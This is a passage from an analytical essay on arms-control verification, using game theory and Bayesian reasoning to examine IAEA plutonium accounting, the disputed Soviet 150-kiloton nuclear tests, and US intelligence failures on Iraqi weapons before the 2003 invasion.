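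Avenhaus and Okada write that various international safeguards systems use this principle. The IAEA follows it only partly, because it publishes its general methods and typical detection levels but keeps its detailed approach to each state in an internal document. Secrecy makes it harder for a cheating state to stay just below the cut-off, but it may weaken deterrence if the state underestimates how strict the test is.

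### How many false alarms does deterrence need?

Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate. If a complying state loses $e$ when inspectors wrongly accuse it, its expected loss is $fe$. A cheating state gains $G$ if it succeeds and loses $b$ if inspectors catch it, so its expected gain is $mG-(1-m)b$. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$(1-m)b - fe \ge mG$$

This is the compliance condition in Avenhaus and Okada's model, with different letters. Their state cannot leave the agreement, but a real one might. If membership is worth $V$ to a complying state before it counts the risk of false accusations, it stays only when

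$$fe \le V$$

Suppose the test is as good as A's suspicion scores, whose two bell curves were two standard deviations apart. Let $G$ be 100, $b$ and $e$ both be 50, and membership be worth 15. The table counts leaving as a loss of 15 so that all three choices are on the same scale.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cheat | Comply | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.1% | +4.2 | −2.5 | −15 | Cheat |
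| 20% | 12.3% | −31.5 | −10 | −15 | Comply |
| 50% | 2.3% | −46.6 | −25 | −15 | Leave |

With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test rarely accuses a complying state, but it misses more than a third of violators, so the state would choose to cheat. At 20 per cent, the state does better by complying and stays in the agreement. At 50 per cent, the test catches nearly every violator, but it accuses complying states so often that they would be better off outside the agreement. In this example, any rate between about 7 and 30 per cent deters cheating without driving the state out. The inspector in Avenhaus and Okada's model would choose the lowest rate in that range.

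The thresholds for the building by the dam were calculated on the assumption that B's behaviour was fixed, so a lower threshold could only mean acting on weaker evidence. If B can adapt, a stricter rule also affects whether B commits a violation. False alarms still weaken deterrence, because they make complying less attractive. If inspectors accused every state regardless of the evidence, a state would gain nothing by obeying the rules.

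Better measurements would allow a much lower false-alarm rate. If the curves were three standard deviations apart, cheating would carry an expected loss of 12.5 even at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At a plant with a standard error of 80 kg, the curves for no missing material and for 8 kg missing are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If accounting were the only safeguard, no false-alarm rate that the state would tolerate could deter it from taking 8 kg.

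What inspectors do after an alarm also matters. Avenhaus and Okada assume that a false accusation harms a state less than getting caught. The table sets these two losses equal, as if a wrongly accused state had no way to clear its name. Suppose instead that an alarm triggers an investigation, which imposes a loss of 2 on any state investigated. The investigation confirms 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms. With the first test's false-alarm rate still at 20 per cent, the expected loss from complying falls from 10 to 1.4, while the expected loss from cheating stays at about 20. A fair and fast investigation therefore lets inspectors use a sensitive alarm without driving honest states away.

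This argument depends on the values of $G$, $b$, $e$ and $V$, which nobody knows for a real government. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more strongly, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on these games, discusses whether deterrence can be quantified and notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that inspections caused the compliance, because many of those parties might not have wanted to cheat.

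The result depends heavily on $G$, the value of cheating. If $G$ were 300, the 20 per cent rate would no longer deter the state, and only rates between about 22 and 30 per cent would work. If $G$ were 500, no rate would both deter the state and keep it in the agreement. A government might value success that highly if it expected a secret AI system to give it lasting military dominance. Inspectors would then need a better test, a heavier penalty for violators, or a way to make membership more valuable.

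### When inspectors learn to ignore alarms

If deterrence works perfectly, every alarm is false. By Bayes' rule, an inspector who has investigated 30 alarms and traced them all to faulty scales should expect the next one to have the same cause. But violations are rare because the threat of investigation deters them, so they may become more common if inspectors act on that expectation and stop investigating.

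Suppose inspectors in the example with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate begin to ignore some alarms at random. The state is deterred only if they act on at least 82 per cent of alarms. If they ignore one in five, the state does better by cheating, even though the official test and its published error rates have not changed.

One safeguard is to make the first response automatic, so that every alarm leads to a second measurement whether or not anyone believes it. A low false-alarm rate can also help inspectors take each alarm seriously, which is an argument for the IAEA's choice of 1 per cent. But with a low rate, more violators go undetected unless the measurements are very good.

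### Cheating within the noise

A careful violator can take so little at a time that measurement error hides the loss. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator removes some plutonium and lets the loss appear in the accounts as part of the ordinary gap, which leaves no false records for inspectors to find. An operator can also shrink the gap by falsifying figures that inspectors do not check, such as the amount of plutonium in waste.

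The larger a plant's measurement error, the more material a thief can take unnoticed, so a dishonest operator has a reason to measure badly. The agency therefore tests the gap and also compares each plant's measurement uncertainty with international standards.

Yearly gaps that are harmless on their own may become a concern if they accumulate over ten years. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, pointed out in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* that yearly gaps of less than 8 kg could add up to more than 8 kg.

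The best reply to this objection is that inspectors can add up the gaps too. Random errors partly cancel over time, so if a plant has a standard error of 2.7 kg a year and someone steals 2 kg a year, the stolen total grows in proportion to the number of years, but the standard error of the summed gaps grows only with the square root of that number. The table shows the chance that inspectors would detect the theft if they tested the running total once, at the end of the period, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

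| Years | Total stolen | Standard error of the total | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 kg | 2.7 kg | 18% |
| 4 | 8 kg | 5.4 kg | 44% |
| 9 | 18 kg | 8.1 kg | 72% |
| 16 | 32 kg | 10.8 kg | 91% |

In real accounts, some errors cancel even faster. One year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so a mistake in measuring it creates a false loss in one year and an equal false gain in the other, which cancel in the running total.

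Detection after 16 years is still a poor result, because by then the thief has enough plutonium for four bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors could check the running total every year, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. When time matters, Avenhaus and Okada suggest judging such rules by the average time to an alarm, which should be long if the state complies and short if it cheats. Under their assumptions, these two averages are enough to choose a rule. In the plant above, testing each year separately would give a false alarm about every 20 years. It would catch the thief after about five and a half years on average, when 11 kg would have been stolen.

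The running total also works badly if the errors are systematic, meaning they go in the same direction every year. A scale that always reads slightly low produces a gap that grows as steadily as a theft does. Suppose the plant also has a persistent error whose size inspectors know only to within a standard deviation of 2 kg a year. Inspectors would never have more than about a 26 per cent chance of detecting the thief, however many years they added together.

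A persistent measurement error seems to have caused a large discrepancy at Japan's older reprocessing plant in Tokaimura. In January 2003 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than originally estimated. An official blamed the difference mostly on poor measurements and miscalculations, and said that Japan had reported it to the IAEA. Independent errors of 1 per cent a year would have produced a standard error of only about 14 kg over the whole period, so random error could not plausibly explain the gap. A persistent mistake in estimating the plutonium in the spent fuel could. More years of data would not have distinguished such a mistake from a slow theft. Inspectors would have had to test the instruments against known standards and check how the operator had calculated the original estimate.

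## Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking a treaty, partly because of a persistent error in measuring nuclear explosions. The error was similar to the one at Tokaimura, which did not cause a dispute between governments. By the 1980s, the two countries had been arguing for more than 20 years about how much evidence a test ban needed.

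### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

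Seismology could not have settled how many inspections were enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Soviet Union had 70 ambiguous tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Seven inspections would have a 42 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and three would have a 20 per cent chance. Scientists can calculate those chances, but they can't determine whether 42 per cent is enough, or whether the extra 22 points justify four more visits by foreigners. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Soviet government regarded inspection without disarmament as little different from espionage. The treaty both countries signed that August did not cover underground tests.

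Telling explosions from earthquakes later became much easier. An explosion pushes rock outwards equally in all directions and produces mainly compression waves, while an earthquake produces mainly shear waves because two blocks of rock slip past each other. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, says that analysts could rule out over 90 per cent of Soviet tremors because the tremors were too deep to be tests or in implausible places for one. It concludes that nobody could credibly hide a test above 10 kilotons (kt), somewhat less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Below that, a state might muffle the explosion in a large underground cavity.

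### Estimating the size of an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kt. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kt, Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 kt after learning that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations could easily detect tests of any of these sizes, but it was difficult to tell a 150 kt test from a 200 kt one.

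Analysts first calculate a magnitude from the height of the first waves to arrive, called P waves, and average it over many stations. They then convert the magnitude $m$ into a yield $Y$, the energy the explosion released, with a formula of the form

$$m = a + b\log_{10}Y + \text{bias correction}$$

The United States had fitted $a$ and $b$ to explosions of known size, mostly its own in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits the waves well, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger there. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80 kt explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula estimated its size at 300 kt.

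Scientists could estimate the bias without access to Kazakhstan, because waves that travel along the Earth's surface largely avoid the hot rock. When they compared explosions that produced equally strong surface waves, the P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 lower in Nevada than at the Soviet sites. Because magnitudes are logarithms, a gap of 0.35 means the P waves from Kazakhstan were about 2.2 times as high. The American value of $b$ was classified, but with a plausible value of 0.75, an uncorrected formula would overstate Soviet yields by a factor of about 2.9.

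When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration later protested privately. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a bias correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields.

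That wish was understandable, but the panel should not have built its caution into the estimate. A government that fears missing a violation can lower its evidence threshold. If its scientists have already inflated the estimate for the same reason, lowering the threshold counts the danger twice, and ministers may not know about the first adjustment.

### How many legal tests would look illegal

American officials described the remaining error as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150 kt test would lie between 75 and 300 kt. The errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so an unbiased formula would give estimates above the limit for half of all tests at exactly 150 kt, and above 300 kt for 2.5 per cent of them.

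The table adds the bias, again assuming that $b$ is 0.75.

| Bias left in the formula | Typical estimate for a 150 kt test | Estimates above 150 kt | Estimates above 300 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 kt | 50% | 2.5% |
| Half (0.175) | 257 kt | 94% | 33% |
| All (0.35) | 439 kt | 99.9% | 86% |

If the Soviet Union had conducted 20 tests exactly at the limit, an unbiased formula would have put about ten of them above it. A formula with half the bias left in would have put about 19 above the limit, including six or seven at more than twice the limit. It would also have put 65 per cent of 100 kt tests above 150 kt, compared with 13 per cent for an unbiased formula. These figures exaggerate the spread a little, because the official factor of two already included some allowance for uncertainty about the bias.

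The bias also made the alarm nearly worthless as evidence. With an unbiased formula, 50 per cent of 300 kt tests would produce an estimate above 300 kt, compared with 2.5 per cent of tests at the limit, so such an estimate has a likelihood ratio of 20. With half the bias left in, the ratio is 2.8, and with all of it, about 1.2. An official who went from suspicion to near certainty on a ratio of 1.2 would be relying on their prior belief, not the new evidence.

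The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used unclassified data and the full correction of 0.35 to estimate the yields of the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. From P waves alone, they got yields of 140 to 176 kt, averaging 153 kt. With half the correction, the estimates for the same six tests would have been 240 to 301 kt. The official estimates for the later tests were probably lower than these figures, because the US government increased its correction several times over the decade.

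A correction somewhat below 0.35 put about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests above the limit. When the Office of Technology Assessment applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. Either both countries were cheating at a similar rate, or both were testing up to the limit and the yield estimates scattered around it. The office's report favours the second explanation and cites statistical studies that found the whole pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150 kt limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the charges of cheating on a failure to account properly for differences between the test sites.

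### Random error and bias

A government can set its cut-off above the legal limit so that random error rarely leads it to flag a complying state. If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a cut-off of 300 kt would wrongly flag only 2.5 per cent of tests at 150 kt. It would also miss half of all tests at 300 kt, but better measurements would allow a lower cut-off that missed fewer of them.

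| Uncertainty factor at 95% | Cut-off that flags 2.5% of tests at the limit | 300 kt tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 300 kt | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 kt | 8% |
| 1.3 | 195 kt | Below 0.1% |

These improvements were realistic. If three methods each have an uncertainty factor of two and their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a factor of about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combining measurements of P waves, surface waves and a third type of wave would give a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large Soviet tests, and that calibrating the test site would reduce it to 1.3.

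As with the plutonium accounts, collecting more data does not remove bias. If half the bias remained in the formula, the average estimate for 25 tests of 150 kt would be about 257 kt, with a usual 95 per cent range of only 224 to 295 kt, so analysts would be more confident in a wrong estimate. Raising the cut-off does not solve the problem either. Keeping false alarms at 2.5 per cent would require a cut-off of 513 kt, but analysts could not choose that number without knowing the size of the bias, in which case they could correct the formula instead.

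Calibration requires an explosion whose yield is known from another method. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The Americans used CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the yield.

In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kt for the Soviet explosion of 14 September, using distant seismic records and earlier calibration curves. This was very close to the on-site measurements, and they concluded that it supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. Their uncertainty factor was 1.28 at the 68 per cent level, or about 1.6 at 95 per cent, so the plausible range was still roughly 70 to 183 kt. A single explosion also calibrates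 the formula only for the rock around it. But such a close match would have been unlikely if the formula had still been overstating yields by a factor of two or three.

Press reports put the CORRTEX readings for the American explosion at 155 to 163 kt, above the 150-kt limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kt. The State Department said that the test complied with the treaty. It was very likely right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a test within the limit could easily produce such readings. Soviet tests had not always received the same benefit of the doubt.

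### The case for the charges

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. Its officials supported this finding with several arguments of varying strength.

One objection was that American scientists had no hard data from the Soviet site. Robert Barker, who led the US delegation to the testing talks, told senators that seismologists were extrapolating from geology far from the Soviet Union. This objection was fair before 1988, and it applied to both the bias correction and the uncertainty. But it meant that the yield estimates could have been too low or too high, so it did not support calling a violation "likely".

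Barker also argued that a test estimated at 150 kt could really have been 300 kt. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300 kt test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of producing an estimate of 150 kt or below, and that three in a row had about a 1 in 64,000 chance of all doing so. This reply somewhat understates the risk, because a violator needs only an estimate low enough to avoid a credible accusation, which could be above 150 kt. If only estimates above 300 kt led to an accusation, a single 300 kt test would escape half the time. Five such tests would all escape only 3 per cent of the time, so a state could hide an occasional violation but would be unlikely to hide a programme of them.

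Officials also disagreed about whether occasional violations mattered. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought they did not, partly because both countries had almost two years after signing to test larger warheads before the limit applied. Barker testified that by the 1980s most Soviet long-range missile warheads were in the 500 kt range, so a secret test of 300 to 450 kt could have real military value.

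The largest explosions in Kazakhstan became noticeably bigger about two years after the limit took effect, and some officials cited this as evidence of a violation. The increase would imply a violation if the Soviet Union had already been testing up to 150 kt, but it might have started well below the limit or moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. There was also speculation that the increase coincided with a change in the American method of estimating yields.

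The weakest argument came from William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, in June 1988. He cited "the totality of evidence", which may have included secret intelligence. Asked by a congressional committee to explain, he said that the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But measurements too imprecise to rule out cheating can't show it either, because they would be about as likely if the Soviet Union were complying (a likelihood ratio near 1).

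The critics' accounts are not fully independent of each other. Gregory van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study before writing his article with Christopher Paine, who worked for an environmental group that favoured a test ban. Sykes sat on the study's advisory panel. This makes the on-site measurements of 1988 especially valuable, because they used a method that the administration preferred. By February 1990 the US government had softened its charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no clear violation of any of the test-ban treaties.

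### What the accusation cost

The United States responded by publicly accusing the Soviet Union and refusing to ratify the treaty. These were among the mildest responses available, so it made sense to require fairly little evidence for them. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations but could be a subject for consultation. Both countries continued to observe the limit, and the Senate finally approved the treaty in September 1990.

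The response still did harm, partly by weakening the evidence. Under the treaty, the two sides were to exchange geological data and the yields of calibration explosions once they had ratified it. The United States delayed ratification, partly on the grounds that it could not measure Soviet tests well enough, so the exchange did not take place until 1988. Many experts doubted the value of yields that nobody could check independently, but even imperfect data might have exposed a twofold bias. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them.

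van der Vink and Paine believe that delay was the purpose. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on testing, and CORRTEX could do nothing to detect secret tests because it needs a cable next to the bomb. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded these limitations as virtues, since time spent on CORRTEX would slow progress towards a complete ban. For them, the delay was a benefit. Supporters of the administration's approach could add that the renegotiated treaty gave the United States on-site measurements it had not had before. How much the false alarm cost therefore depends partly on whether one wanted a complete test ban.

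### Who decides what is adequate?

Nancy Gallagher's 1999 book *The Politics of Verification*, which shares its title with van der Vink and Paine's article, examines test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. According to Daley's summary, she argues that monitoring technology limits what a government can reasonably believe but does not determine what counts as adequate verification. In her account, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and they sometimes exploit real uncertainty to block an agreement they dislike.

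The history of the 150 kt limit supports her. In 1974 American officials considered yield estimates adequate if they were accurate to within a factor of two. In the 1980s the standard became a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy the administration claimed for CORRTEX. The stricter standard was not necessarily a pretext, since Soviet weapons had changed in the meantime, but no discovery in seismology required it.

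The choice of how to express uncertainty also left room for politics. Around an estimate of 150 kt, a range of roughly 115 to 195 kt represents a factor of 1.3. If that range has 50 per cent confidence, the same uncertainty is a factor of about 1.5 at 80 per cent confidence or 2 at 95 per cent. An advocate could make the same system sound precise or hopeless by changing the confidence level.

Her argument does not extend to the claim that the Soviet Union had probably tested above 150 kt, because that was a factual claim and a political settlement could not make it true. Scientists could measure the bias, estimate the random error and calculate how often legal tests would set off a given alarm. They could also show that the readings were about what two complying countries would produce. A president could have accepted all of this and still rejected the treaty because a factor-of-two uncertainty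 was too large, but he could not reasonably have treated that uncertainty as evidence of cheating.

The prior lies somewhere in between. Records of past tests can shift it, but they can't establish how far an official should trust the Soviet leadership. Military experts can estimate what a 300 kt test would add to a weapons programme, but someone has to weigh that gain against the harm of a false accusation.

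The Office of Technology Assessment compared the treaty with a 55 mph speed limit and suggested that an estimate of about 180 to 190 kt would be enough to conclude that a violation had likely taken place. A cut-off of 185 kt would wrongly flag 28 per cent of tests at the 150 kt limit if the uncertainty factor were two, and 6 per cent if it were 1.3. Either rate might be acceptable if the next step is a private question to Moscow, but 28 per cent is far too high for a public charge.

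## Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2007: evidence for the use of force

The United States responded to the suspected Soviet tests by accusing the Soviet Union and delaying a treaty. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Four years later, the same president, George W. Bush, received much stronger evidence that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor. He decided not to bomb the reactor, but Israel, which had the same evidence, did.

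### Why the prior on Iraq was high

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN required it to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors soon discovered how much American intelligence had missed. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the result of an inquiry that Bush ordered, shows that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than the intelligence agencies believed in November 1990, when they judged that it was unlikely to have one before the late 1990s. They had also thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres.

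Iraq had also lied to the inspectors and hidden nuclear documents and equipment. It disclosed much of its past work only after Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995. Inspections stopped in 1998 because Saddam would not let the inspectors do their work.

This history justified a high prior, since Saddam had built such weapons, used some and concealed others. It also showed that American agencies could overlook a large programme, so their failure to see one was only weak evidence that Iraq had none. But it did not show what Iraq was doing in 2002. For several years the agencies did not infer current activity from the history alone, and as late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards restarting its nuclear programme.

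The WMD Commission blamed analysts for gradually treating their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction as a fact that new evidence had to fit, but not for having the suspicion.

### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, during the debate about going to war, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of that committee's later inquiry, the agencies had never produced one on Iraq's weapons programmes. They finished the requested estimate in early October.

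In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and mobile factories for biological agents. Most of them also judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by 2007 to 2009.

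Almost all of this was wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, no biological weapons and no mobile factories.

The estimate did contain warnings. The agencies acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question because it considered the evidence inadequate. Such doubts were harder to notice in the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The secret text begins with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, while the public version begins with "Iraq has continued".

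Discussing all the weapons together also made it easy to pair the agencies' high confidence about chemical weapons with the much greater harm a nuclear bomb could do. Under the threshold rule, a government should multiply the harm from each weapon by the probability of that weapon.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on one attempted purchase. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets.

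All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. But the strength of this evidence also depends on how likely Iraq was to buy such tubes without a nuclear programme. The tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's conventional weapons specialists nevertheless called rockets a highly unlikely use. Their two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions.

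Suppose Iraq had a 70 per cent chance of ordering such tubes if it had a nuclear programme, and a 60 per cent chance if it was only making rockets. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the order raises the probability of a nuclear programme from a prior of 30 per cent to 33 per cent. An analyst who wrongly believed that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets might put the second figure at 5 per cent. The ratio would then be 14, and the same order would raise the probability from 30 per cent to 86 per cent.

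The size of the order was another reason for doubt. According to the Department of Energy, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this poor design to make one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever operated.

A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. In our example, this simple check could have reduced the probability from 86 to 33 per cent.

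### One informant and a hundred reports

Most of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. A foreign intelligence service passed on what he said but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports without checking whether he was reliable.

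If an analyst treated each of 100 reports as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 13,800, enough to raise a prior of 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Nobody did this calculation, but the WMD Commission warned that daily reports on one topic can seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source.

Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that an informant like Curveball would come forward if Iraq had a programme, and a 10 per cent chance that an asylum seeker would invent such a story if it did not. His evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 3, because it is three times as likely with a programme as without one. A fabricator can invent many reports as easily as one, so further reports do not raise this ratio unless someone can check what he says about the programme itself. Analysts confirmed some of the places he described,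 but a sceptical CIA officer pointed out that this showed only that he had been there.

The agencies also cited one report from each of three other informants. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified one of these informants as a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report. The table uses an assumed ratio of 3 for any informant who deserves any weight.

| How an analyst counts the informants | Combined ratio | From a prior of 50% | From a prior of 80% |
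|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable, independent informants | 81 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Curveball only | 3 | 75% | 92.3% |
| None worth counting | 1 | 50% | 80% |

An analyst with a prior of 80 per cent would still have thought Iraq probably had biological weapons after discarding every informant's reports. Her conclusion would have been wrong but defensible, and she could have told ministers that it was based on Iraq's past, not on new evidence.

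Curveball's story also affected the judgement about chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had gradually been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They moved away from that view after Curveball's reports, reasoning that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

In 2002 analysts saw more suspicious activity in satellite images of Iraqi ammunition depots and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They did not realise that satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled since 2001. Twice as many photographs will show roughly twice as many lorries whether or not the lorries carry chemical weapons, so the increase in observed activity had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

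Several Western intelligence services reached similar conclusions about Iraq, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. They had shared many reports without revealing the sources, so none could tell how often they were relying on the same people.

### What the empty inspections should have changed

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before they left in March 2003. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of forbidden weapons. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council on 7 March that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

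If each inspection had only a 2 per cent chance of finding weapons that existed, an empty inspection would have a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and would barely lower the probability that Iraq had weapons. Many empty inspections together would lower it a great deal, unless Iraq had found a way to defeat every inspection. The last column of the table assumes a 20 per cent chance that any weapons were hidden that well.

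| Empty inspections | Probability of weapons, if each inspection could find them | Probability of weapons, with a 20% chance of perfect hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 35% | 55% |
| 200 | 7% | 46% |
| 300 | 0.9% | 45% |

Fear of Iraqi deception was therefore a good reason to lower the probability of weapons by less after an empty search, but not to leave it unchanged. An empty search can't make weapons more probable, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons. Yet some CIA analysts treated failed searches as a sign of successful hiding. In a memorandum about the mobile factories, the agency wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors in the 1990s "indicate they are well hidden".

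Analysts explained away other evidence in the same way. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile factories used. The analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

Overcounting the informants also made it harder to learn from the inspections. An analyst who treated four informants as independent might have reached 99.7 per cent confidence. If she allowed a 20 per cent chance that Iraq could hide everything from the inspectors, 300 inspections that found nothing would lower her confidence only to 98.5 per cent.

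The 2 per cent figure is invented. Real inspectors often went where they expected to find something, which made an empty result more informative than one from a random site. If they had used foreign intelligence to choose sites where each visit had a 50 per cent chance of finding any real weapons, five empty visits would have reduced a prior of 80 per cent to 11 per cent, provided each visit's chance of missing the weapons was independent of the others.

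There was time for more inspections. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspectors, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. American agencies did not expect an Iraqi bomb for several years unless Iraq obtained weapons-grade material from abroad. Because the breakout time was long and inspectors were already in the country, an invasion should have required close to the strongest evidence.

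Supporters of the war replied that waiting had drawbacks too. Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only under the threat of invasion, and the United States could not keep its troops in the region indefinitely. Sanctions were also weakening. According to the October 2002 estimate, Iraq's illicit oil income had grown from $580 million in 1998 to about $3 billion. These were reasons to set a deadline for the inspections, but they did not make Iraq more likely to have the weapons.

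### The one percent doctrine

Some people argued for acting on much weaker evidence. In November 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney was told that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met leaders of al-Qaeda. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb had to be treated as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

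In the threshold formula, a threshold of 1 per cent means that $S$ is 99 times $E$. If a mistaken invasion would kill 50,000 more people than continued inspections, invading on a 1 per cent chance that the weapons existed would make sense only if, when they did exist, invading would save about five million more lives than inspections. A nuclear attack on a large city might cause harm on that scale, but the invasion would have to prevent almost all of that harm and inspections would have to prevent almost none of it.

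Taken literally, the doctrine is worse than a low threshold, because treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty leaves the harm to an innocent country out of the calculation. Under the original loss table for the building by the dam, A would launch a strike with an expected loss of about 60 to avoid an expected loss of 1 from doing nothing. If ten countries each had a 1 per cent chance of hiding a bomb programme, the doctrine would lead to ten attacks, with a 90 per cent chance that all ten countries were innocent.

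As with A's options, a very low threshold makes much more sense for a mild response, such as asking Pakistan to question its scientists.

A severe response can also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies judged that Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being. They thought he would be more likely to attack, or perhaps help al-Qaeda do so, if he believed he was about to lose power. They had low confidence in these judgements. But if they were right, and Iraq had possessed the weapons, an invasion might have led Saddam to use them.

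Suskind's account does not prove that the doctrine caused the Iraq war. The administration told the public that Iraq had the weapons, and anyone who believed that could support an invasion without accepting a low threshold of evidence.

### A reactor near the Euphrates

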